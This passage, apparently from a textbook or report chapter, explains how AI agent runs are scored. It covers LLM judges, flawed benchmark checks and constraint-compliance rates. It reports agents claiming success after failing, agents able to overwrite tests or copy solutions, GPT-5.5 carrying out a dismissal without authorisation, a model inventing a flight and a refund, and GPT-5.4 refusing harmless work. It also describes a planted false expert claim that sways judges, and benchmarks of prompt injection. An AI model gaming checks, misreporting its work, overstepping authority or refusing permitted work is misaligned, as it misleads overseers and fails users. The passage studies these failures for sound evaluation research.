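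In some of its mistakes, the judge accepted a failed run as a success. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the right box in the cart but didn't pay, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

### Judges that can inspect the records

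Much of this evidence concerns older models that could only read what the tester gave them. A transcript can also lack the fact needed to judge the outcome. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails a slide deck to the group the user named. The transcript looks routine, and only the records show that the group includes an address outside the company. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues more generally for judges that can reread files, query databases and rerun important steps before they decide. Some benchmarks, including ShellBench, already let the judge inspect the agent's files.

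In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same models judge 516 agent runs with and without access to tools. Tools raised the F1 of the verdicts from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the gains on database tasks were only 1.8 and 6.4 points, and even with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 57% of the failed database runs successful.

The judge usually inspected the evidence. About nine in ten of DeepSeek's errors on database tasks came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from correct evidence. One file task asked the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found that one copy of each file was still in the old folder and concluded that this broke the rule, but then decided that the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

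Stronger judges do better, although tools don't help all of them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) paired recordings of people doing computer tasks with either the right instruction or a closely related wrong one. On the 528 hardest examples, tools for searching the recording raised GPT-5.5's accuracy, averaged over successful and failed cases, from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. The judges searched saved screenshots and action logs, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with access to the live records.

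Narrow questions are easier for a judge than verdicts on whole runs. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 with tools agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 941 separate decisions. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 3.3%, so most of its disagreement with the reviewers could be noise. Small errors add up when a run has to pass a list of criteria. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 whole tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with them on 97.3% of the items and 113 of the tasks.

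This supports splitting the checks between code and a judge, as Microsoft's quiet-room test does. In the refund task, code could check the refund and the desk, and a judge could decide whether the customer said yes.

Even a judge that has found the right evidence may not act on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools and added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across five datasets, this sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had got right without it. In one case, the judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied as required, and failed the run anyway. In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge similarly reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the supposed expert.

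The sentence still had about half its usual effect when the researchers inserted it into the trajectory as one of the agent's own messages. Simple countermeasures reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A company that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the first reviewer's notes out of the judge's prompt.

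## Errors in end-state checks

An end-state check doesn't rely on the agent's account, but it can still give the wrong result if the tester is wrong about what the final records should be. If the tester in the refund task built the golden state from a reference solution that cancels the desk by mistake, run D, which cancelled the customer's desk, would be the only run to pass. Run A would fail, and no one could detect the mistake from the score alone.

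A checker can pass a failed run (a wrong pass) or fail a successful one (a wrong fail). Both kinds of error have shifted published scores by tens of percentage points.

### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Outcome validity:** the checker passes a run if and only if the agent did the task.
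- **Task validity:** an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test.

A benchmark lacks outcome validity if a faulty patch can pass its incomplete test suite. Task validity fails if an agent can find the answer key, or if the task is one that even a capable agent fails because it is impossible.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them in depth. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. The resulting errors ranged from a few percentage points on WebArena to 100 on SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark on which an agent could get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

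### The agent that did nothing

Some of τ-bench's simulated customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks, an agent that does nothing leaves the right end state. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, which could read the policy and use the tools, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

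Refusal tasks belong in the test because refusing is a skill, but they make the total score hard to interpret. An agent that scored 50% on the airline tasks might have left the database alone in all the refusal tasks and completed only 19% of the others. The checklist recommends reporting a trivial agent's score, which would at least warn readers of this possibility.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, explain that τ-bench's current software treats an empty reply as a technical fault. It retries the run up to three times and, if the fault persists, leaves the run out of the average. An agent that doesn't reply therefore no longer gets credit, but leaving runs out causes a different problem, described below.

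In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released corrected tasks as part of τ³-bench, a successor to Yao and colleagues' original. The project's code page, *tau2-bench*, lists more than 75 fixes to wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints. But when the agent is supposed to refuse a request, one that changes nothing still produces the right end state, so checking the records alone can't show whether it understood the policy.

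### How failed runs pass

Many wrong passes come from tests that check too few cases or check for something easier than the task. KernelBench tests how well agents write fast programs for graphics chips by comparing each program's output with a reference on random inputs. The tests varied the numbers in those inputs but never their shape or memory layout, so a program that failed on inputs of other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

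CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites, had a similar flaw. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause, and the checker looked for the pause command in the database's log. The log showed that the agent had sent the command, but not whether the database had carried it out. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until the developers fixed the check.

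τ-bench's string check is also too generous on a few tasks. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the reply has to contain text copied directly from the database. An agent could pass these by dumping the entire database into its reply.

An agent can also interfere with the checker. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. The agent could overwrite the archived files without the password, replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Storing the tests and answers where the agent can't access them prevents this. This protection matters even more when developers use the checker's verdict as a training reward, as Li and colleagues did, because training can reinforce any shortcut that passes the check.

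### Two accidental passes on one airline task

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) mainly studied agents that pass tasks while breaking rules, but they also found flaws in τ-bench during their manual review. In the clearest example, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids cancelling or changing the ticket, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged.

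In one run, GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance. It then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allows. The simulated user chose an option and confirmed it, but included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message. GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking, and the run passed because the database hadn't changed.

If the conversation had lasted one more turn, GPT-5 would have booked the flight and failed the task. The written requirements only forbid canceling or changing the old reservation, and a new booking does neither. But the database comparison rejects every change, including legitimate ones that the task's designers didn't think of.

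Mistral-Large-3 passed the same task after handling it badly. It offered to cancel the ticket anyway, promised a $100 certificate that the policy doesn't provide, and invented a flight without searching for one. The customer agreed to the cancellation, and the conversation again ended before the agent could act. So a good run and a bad run both passed because the simulated user stopped too early. With one more turn, both would probably have failed, and that result would have been correct only for Mistral's run.

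Cao and colleagues found few cases of this kind and examined only three models. But Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* lists early endings among the common failures in its audit of the simulated users.

### How correct runs fail

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard describes the kinds of fault in the 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out of their reliability study. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. In some tasks, the requested action is impossible because the task is set on a date that has already passed.

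*SABER* (2025), whose corrections contributed to τ³-bench, adds that the airline's booking policies contradict each other. It also found ambiguous retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file.

Newer tasks have similar faults. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs of τ³-bench's banking tasks against their reference solutions and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. The expected result in these tasks either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on something they didn't specify. Some fixes required changes to the tools as well as the tasks.

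Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid after the earlier repairs, and fixed them while translating the benchmark into Japanese. On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of runs in the English original and 78% in the Japanese version. Each version had only 18 runs, but the change of language can't easily explain the rise, because the same model's score on the unrepaired tasks fell from 95% to 85%. The broken tasks had also understated the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5-4B, a much weaker model that passed 17% of runs on these six tasks before the repair and none after.

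Faulty tasks can have a modest effect on an agent's average score. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) recalculated the scores of four agent designs on τ-bench's retail tasks after removing those with faulty references or instructions. The best design's score rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, and the order of the four barely changed. Such errors matter little for comparing designs, but a company can't use a test with several faulty tasks to find out whether its agent fails one refund in twenty.

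A check can also break after its release. OSWorld's browser tasks rely on live websites, and its scripts look for particular elements on the pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. Version 2.1 of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks, some of which had also broken after release. After the repairs, there was no task that every agent failed. When every agent fails a task, it is therefore worth inspecting the checker before concluding that the task is hard.

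### Software tests as end-state checks

In coding tasks, the end state is a set of changed files, which is checked with a test suite instead of a database comparison. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its patch makes a hidden set of failing tests pass without breaking others.

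OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand implementation details that the issue doesn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
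- In 18.8%, the tests cover features that the issue doesn't describe. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous faults.

These percentages apply to the hard tasks, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. But the flawed tasks found there number about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed.

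OpenAI also found that the models' training data had included some of the solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning included a parameter, learned from the software's release notes, that the tests require but the issue doesn't. This undermines task validity, because a model can pass by reproducing a memorized detail that a better programmer couldn't guess. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

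OpenAI retracted that recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates from a similar audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share OpenAI considers sound. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, but these make up at most 9.4% of the benchmark, and together with the sound tasks they total at most about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken in other ways, perhaps by guessing or remembering hidden requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some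 models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at tasks that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding wrong fails. Finding wrong passes requires examining the patches that passed. The evaluation group METR did this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without being told who or what had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one.

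The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

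Only some of these are wrong passes. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests should ideally have caught them. Maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

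In METR's study, maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because with so few issues the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't specifically choose tasks that strong models kept failing. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so flawed tests cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

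Wrong passes can also change leaderboard rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard were wrong because incorrect patches had passed inadequate tests.

### Correcting a success rate for checker error

If a tester knows how often the checker is wrong, they can estimate the true success rate. Two quantities are needed:

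- sensitivity, the share of successful runs that the checker passes;
- specificity, the share of failed runs that the checker fails.

If the true success rate is *p*, the expected observed rate is:

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs, and the checker has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.56. Wrong fails remove six points and wrong passes add two. Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

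*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60, the same as before. It works only if the two error measures (here 0.90 and 0.95) add up to more than 1, since otherwise the checker does no better than chance.

The golden-state check in the refund task passed runs A, C and F. If only A counts as a success, the check has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 3/5, because it failed three of the five bad runs. The correction turns the observed 50% into (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / (1 + 0.6 − 1), or 17%, which matches the true rate of one run in six.

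In practice, the tester has to estimate both measures by having experts label a sample of runs, including some that the checker failed. Small errors in these estimates matter. If the tester in the first example estimated the sensitivity as 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 68% instead of 60%. Running each task more often doesn't remove the checker's errors, because a checker with a faulty reference fails the same correct solution every time.

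If the checker has the same error rates for every agent, the better agent still has the higher expected score, although the gap between agents shrinks. With unequal error rates, the ranking can reverse:

| Agent | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

X is the better agent, but Y scores three points higher. This could happen if X often finds valid solutions that the reference doesn't allow, while Y more often exploits a weak test. Correcting both scores with X's error rates would make the comparison less accurate, raising Y to 0.64. The tester therefore needs labelled runs from each agent.

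τ-bench's practice of leaving out empty replies caused a much larger reversal. Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply, and the software dropped such runs, along with those that ended in malformed tool calls. Yano and colleagues compared the resulting scores with scores that count these runs as failures:

| Model | Faulty runs left out | Faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
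| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% |

Counting more failures can't raise a score, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gain is probably variation between runs. Qwen3.5-4B's 65-point drop is far too large to explain that way. The software had removed the worst runs before averaging, so the error wasn't in the final database comparison. A benchmark should therefore publish how many runs each score includes and how many it left out.

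## Constraint satisfaction

A constraint is a condition that a run must meet in addition to reaching its goal. In the refund task, the goal is to refund the customer $40 for the lamp, and the shop's three rules are constraints. An agent can reach the goal but break a rule on the way, as in run C, where it paid the refund without asking who was writing.

### Kinds of constraint

What a tester has to inspect depends on what the constraint limits.

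| What the constraint limits | Example | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The result | The trip must cost no more than $1,500 | The end state or the finished plan |
| What must stay unchanged | The desk must still be on order | The starting state and the end state |
| The route | Verify identity before paying, and get the customer's yes | The trajectory |
| What the agent says | Don't reveal another customer's address | The agent's messages |

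One sentence of a policy can combine several of these. For example, "Refund up to $50 once the customer has confirmed" limits both the result and the steps taken to reach it. Constraints on the steps, also called trajectory constraints, are the hardest to verify with end-state checks.

### Why no end-state check can catch run C

Run C passed all four end-state checks applied to it earlier, and no end-state check can give it a different verdict from run A. The two runs end with identical records, and an end-state check's verdict depends only on the end state, so it must be the same for both. But A kept the identity rule and C broke it, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

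A language model that reads the database can't distinguish the two cases either, because it gets the same input in both. Collecting more runs doesn't help. If 80% of the runs that end in state *s* kept the rule, the most accurate end-state check passes every run that ends in *s*, including the 20% that broke the rule.

The one exception is an environment whose state includes a log of actions, like the identity log suggested earlier for the shop. A and C then end in different states, so the proof doesn't apply. The log has to preserve the order of events, and the agent must be unable to edit it. A note saying "identity verified" that the agent types into a support ticket doesn't count, because it is only the agent's own report. If the log is also complete, the end state in effect contains the whole trajectory.

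### Conditions on a whole trajectory

Researchers in automated planning worked out a precise way to write such rules twenty years ago. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language of the international planning competitions. Its earlier versions stated a goal as a condition on the final state. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the language to cover every state that a plan passes through. If those states are *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and *p* and *q* are conditions, then:

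- "at end *p*" holds if *p* is true in *s*ₙ;
- "always *p*" holds if *p* is true in every state from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ;
- "sometime-before *p* *q*" holds if, whenever *p* is true in a state *s*ᵢ, *q* was true in some earlier state *s*ⱼ, with *j* < *i*.

For the refund task, a tester could write the rules "at end (lamp refunded)", "always (desk on order)" and "sometime-before (lamp refunded) (identity verified)". Run A satisfies the last rule because the agent verifies identity before it refunds the lamp. Run C violates that rule because the agent refunds the lamp without verifying identity first. The "always" rule would also fail if an agent cancelled the desk and then reinstated it, which a state diff would not detect.

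PDDL3's constraints refer to facts that are true in a state, not to actions. Gerevini and Long saw the value of including actions but left them out of PDDL3. The shop's database has no field for a verified identity, so the tester would have to add one, which amounts to keeping a small log.

These conditions also differ in when a violation becomes certain. In *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017) note that planning software can discard a partial plan as soon as it breaks an "always" rule, but has to wait for the complete plan to judge an "at end" condition. Similarly, software can stop an agent from issuing a refund before the identity check, but nobody can say that the agent has missed its goal until the run stops.

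Researchers now use these rules to test language models. *LexiCon* (2025) generates planning problems with PDDL3 constraints, describes them in ordinary language, and uses a program to check the model's plan.

### Micro and macro rates

With several constraints per run, there are three common ways to summarise the results:

- micro rate = constraints satisfied in all runs / constraints in all runs
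- macro rate = runs that satisfy every constraint / runs
- violations per run = constraints broken in all runs / runs

"Macro" has a different meaning here from the one it had for F1, where it was the mean of the tasks' scores.

*TravelPlanner* (2024), an early benchmark for planning trips, reports micro and macro rates separately for the user's explicit requirements, which it calls hard constraints, and for eight kinds of commonsense constraint that the request doesn't mention. Its final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint. The trips last three, five or seven days, and the agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database of around four million entries, according to *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025), which tests agents on the benchmark.

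The rates can be very far apart. Here are two sets of ten plans, with ten constraints on each plan.

| Ten plans | Micro rate | Macro rate | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plan breaks one constraint | 90% | 0% | 1 |
| Nine plans break none, one breaks all ten | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Both sets have the same micro rate and the same number of violations per run, but no traveller in the first set gets a plan that meets all the requirements, while nine out of ten in the second set do. With *m* constraints per run and a micro rate of *q*, the macro rate can range from 1 − *m*(1 − *q*), or zero if that is negative, up to *q*. If each of the ten constraints independently had a 90% chance of being met, the macro rate would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

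A developer who wants to know which rules an agent tends to break needs the rate for each rule. A customer cares more about the macro rate, as long as every constraint on the list matters.

### Following a company handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap is between nearly and fully compliant runs for recent models. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in a fictional company with files and simulated services such as email, chat and a calendar. The request is short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails. The rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which the agent must find and read. Details such as who may approve an expense change with every task, so an agent can't rely on having seen another version.

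Programs check 824 criteria, or about 13 per task. Of these, 592 require something to have happened and 232 forbid something. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three departing employees. The calendar must end with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus the three interviews, and the mailbox must still hold its original seven messages.

In July 2026, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning effort, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came next among other developers' models, with 23.5%. Panavas and colleagues also counted how many runs of earlier models would pass if they could miss one criterion:

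| Model | Every criterion met | At most one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | about 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% |

Opus 4.8 at default effort scores lower than GPT-5.5 on the strict measure but much higher on the lenient one. The lenient figures are less reassuring when the agents miss something important, and Panavas and colleagues say that what they miss is frequently a control such as an approval. In one task, only two named people may authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who isn't one of them emails an order to dismiss somebody that day. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that the researchers examined. In one of these, it searched for the required authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway, which shouldn't count as nearly right.

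In the pharmacy example, the handbook requires a laboratory result from the last six months, and the one on file was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash emailed the request to the insurer without opening the file. The run failed because the benchmark's programs, which read only the final state of the files and services, found the forbidden email. If the result had been two days newer, the email would have been allowed, and the programs couldn't have detected that the agent never looked at the date.

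Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SOPBench*, check the route directly. A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a company's written instructions for a job, and the benchmark now has 167 tools in seven areas of customer service. The first version, *AgentOrca*, had 663 tasks in five areas and required a run to pass three checks:

1. A program that has the rules in code finds no action that they forbid.
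2. The final database matches the one that this program produces.
3. Every required verification comes before the action that depends on it.

An agent might book a driving test for a customer, who must be at least 16 and have passed a knowledge test. If the agent looks up neither fact but the customer happens to qualify, the final database is still correct. The last check is meant to catch such lucky guesses. The researchers also varied which conditions each customer met, so in some tasks the agent should have refused. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and six other models passed between 31% and 49%, though all of these models are now old.

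### Which violations count

Evaluations differ on whether a refused attempt counts as a violation. Suppose an agent tries to refund a lamp before verifying the customer's identity. The tool refuses, so the agent verifies the identity and then issues the refund successfully. Banerjee and colleagues count refused attempts, so they would record a violation if the task declared the early call forbidden. Shao and colleagues count only committed violations, which are forbidden changes that took effect. AutoOntologyBench logs a rejected request but doesn't count it.

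Attempted violations measure the agent's behavior, while committed violations measure the combined behavior of the agent and the software that restrains it. A shop that wants to know what happened to its customers needs the count of committed violations. If it plans to move the agent to a system with weaker permissions, it should look at the attempts, since some of them would succeed there.

A low violation count may also mean that few tasks could record a violation. In Shao and colleagues' tests, excluding successful runs in which the agent committed a violation lowered the success rate by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But this exclusion can change the rate in only two of the benchmark's 16 groups of tasks, so the small overall drop is weak evidence of how well the agents follow policy in tasks where one applies.

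A similar problem arises when a rule never applies. "Sometime-before (lamp refunded) (identity verified)" holds automatically if the agent never refunds the lamp. A tester can count the rule as satisfied, which is logically correct, or leave it out of the total. Counting it raises the micro rate for agents that seldom act. Leaving it out measures more fairly how the agent behaves when the rule applies, but the rate may then rest on only a few runs.

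The number of violations also depends on how the rule is written. Gerevini and Long give the example of a tour on which every tourist should visit Paris. If five tourists miss it, PDDL3 counts one violation when the rule is "all tourists visit Paris" and five when each tourist has a separate rule. Similarly, an agent that reveals the addresses of 500 customers in one email could have committed one violation or 500. PDDL3 lets the user give each rule a weight, so that a serious breach counts for more than a trivial one. The weights are a matter of judgement, but so is a plain count, which weights every violation equally.

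### The six refund runs

The table shows how the shop's three rules apply to the six runs. In the table, "verify identity before doing anything else" means before changing any records. Read literally, the rule would also forbid run E's handover, because the agent hadn't verified the customer's identity first.

| Run | Identity first | Customer's yes before the refund | No other changes | All rules kept |
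|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| B | Not in play | Not in play | Kept | Yes |
| C | Broken | Kept | Kept | No |
| D | Kept | Kept | Broken | No |
| E | Not in play | Not in play | Kept | Yes |
| F | Kept | Kept | Kept | Yes |

The macro rate is 4/6, or 67%, and there are 0.33 violations per run. The micro rate is 16/18, or 89%, if rules that never came into play count as satisfied, and 12/14, or 86%, if they are excluded. The agent kept all the rules in only two of the four runs in which it made a refund.

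A compliance rate measures only whether runs follow the written rules. Run B complies because none of the three rules covers what the agent says. If the shop added a rule that the agent must tell customers only the truth, B and F would break it, and only A and E would comply.

### Compliance by doing nothing

E follows every rule because it makes no changes. An agent that handed every customer to a colleague would also have a perfect record on all three measures, without refunding anyone.

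*ClawsBench* shows the same effect in real agents. It scores each of its 24 safety tasks from −1 to 1. Harmful actions, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider, can make the score negative. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes the task safely can score up to 1. Two rates are calculated from these scores: the share of runs with a negative score (unsafe actions) and the share with at least 0.8 (safe completions).

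The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without documentation for the simulated services and a set of general working rules. Without them, it took no unsafe actions but completed none of the safety or ordinary tasks. With them, it completed 63% of the ordinary tasks. It safely completed 50% of the safety tasks and acted unsafely in 23%. Because the model was the same in both tests, the absence of unsafe actions in the first reflected its inability to navigate the services rather than caution.

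With the full instructions, GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate of the six models, at 7%, but this was partly due to inaction. It refused to work in 39 runs after reading a harmless warning that authentication was disabled. The unsafe rate alone doesn't distinguish these refusals from good judgement, so the rate of safe completions should appear alongside it.

### How much a clean record proves

An agent that breaks no rules in 100 runs could still break them fairly often. If it breaks a rule with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so 100 clean runs can't rule out a violation rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a shop that made 10,000 refunds a month would have about 300 violations. It would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one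 in a thousand.

This total should include only runs in which the rule applied. If the agent made a refund in only 20 of the 100 runs, only those 20 test "identity before refund", and the upper limit rises from 3% to almost 14%, the same limit given earlier for 20 passes in a row.

### Do safety scores measure more than ability?

Several benchmarks test general safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than one company's rules. If capable models do better on everything, a safety score may add little to an ordinary test of knowledge. But an incapable model may look safe because its harmful actions fail. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether four such benchmarks measure the same thing and how closely their scores follow capability.

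The benchmarks differ in what they ask of a model:

- R-Judge shows it records of past agent runs and asks whether each was unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks of several steps.
- AgentDojo also plants instructions, and it checks the environment to see whether the attack worked.

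The researchers ran each benchmark's official code once per model on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. AgentDojo covered only five models, too few to compare. They measured ability with MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. To compare how two tests ordered the models, they used rank correlation, which is +1 when the tests give the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed.

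R-Judge's main score, the F1 for spotting unsafe runs, has a basic weakness in that it rewards answering "unsafe" every time. Because 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that does this has a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5.

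The benchmarks also rank models very differently. These are four of the 18 models that completed the three larger tests, with higher scores meaning safer or more accurate:

| Model | R-Judge, share of safe records recognised | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
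| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last on recognising safe records. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to inability, because the benchmark scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Its InjecAgent result is also uncertain. The model gave a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and resisted 32% of the attacks in those cases. Over all 300, the figure would be 12% if the invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 74% if they counted as safe.

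Recognising danger in a record is a different skill from refusing to cause it, so the tests can disagree without any of them being wrong, and a developer can't use one score as a stand-in for another. A small sample can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. With seven models, the scores on R-Judge's safe records and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

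Some safety scores track ability more closely than others, even within one benchmark. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that models recognised had a correlation of only +0.16. Wang and colleagues also compared the combined MMLU and GPQA score with three outside tests. The correlation was +0.60 with success on τ²-bench's retail tasks, +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The last result suggests that more knowledgeable models behaved worse in the scenarios, but this is uncertain because the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers included newer models, for a total of 40.

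They then tested what the safety scores added after adjusting for ability. AgentHarm still correlated at +0.72 with resisting jailbreaks (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97). This is reassuring about AgentHarm but not surprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. None of the three safety scores had a clear relationship with success on the retail tasks. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between safety and task success.

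## Correct results reached by breaking rules

A corrupt success is a run that passes the checker even though the agent broke a rule along the way. Run C is a corrupt success under every end-state check described earlier, because the agent skipped the identity check. A false success is a failed run that the agent reports as done, like run B. End-state checks catch run B but miss run C, so a shop that has dealt with false successes may still have many corrupt ones.

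Whether a run counts as a corrupt success depends on the checker and the rules. Run D, which cancelled the desk, is a corrupt success under targeted assertions but an ordinary failure under a golden-state comparison. Run F followed the shop's three rules but misquoted the refund, so it is corrupt only if the rules cover what the agent says. Published studies use different checkers and rules, which greatly affects the rates of corrupt success they report.

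### Six tests for a passing run

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. GPT-5 also served as the judge, reading the policy, the task's reference information and the whole transcript before applying six yes-or-no tests. Four tests cover what the researchers call procedural integrity, and the last two cover how well the agent served the customer.

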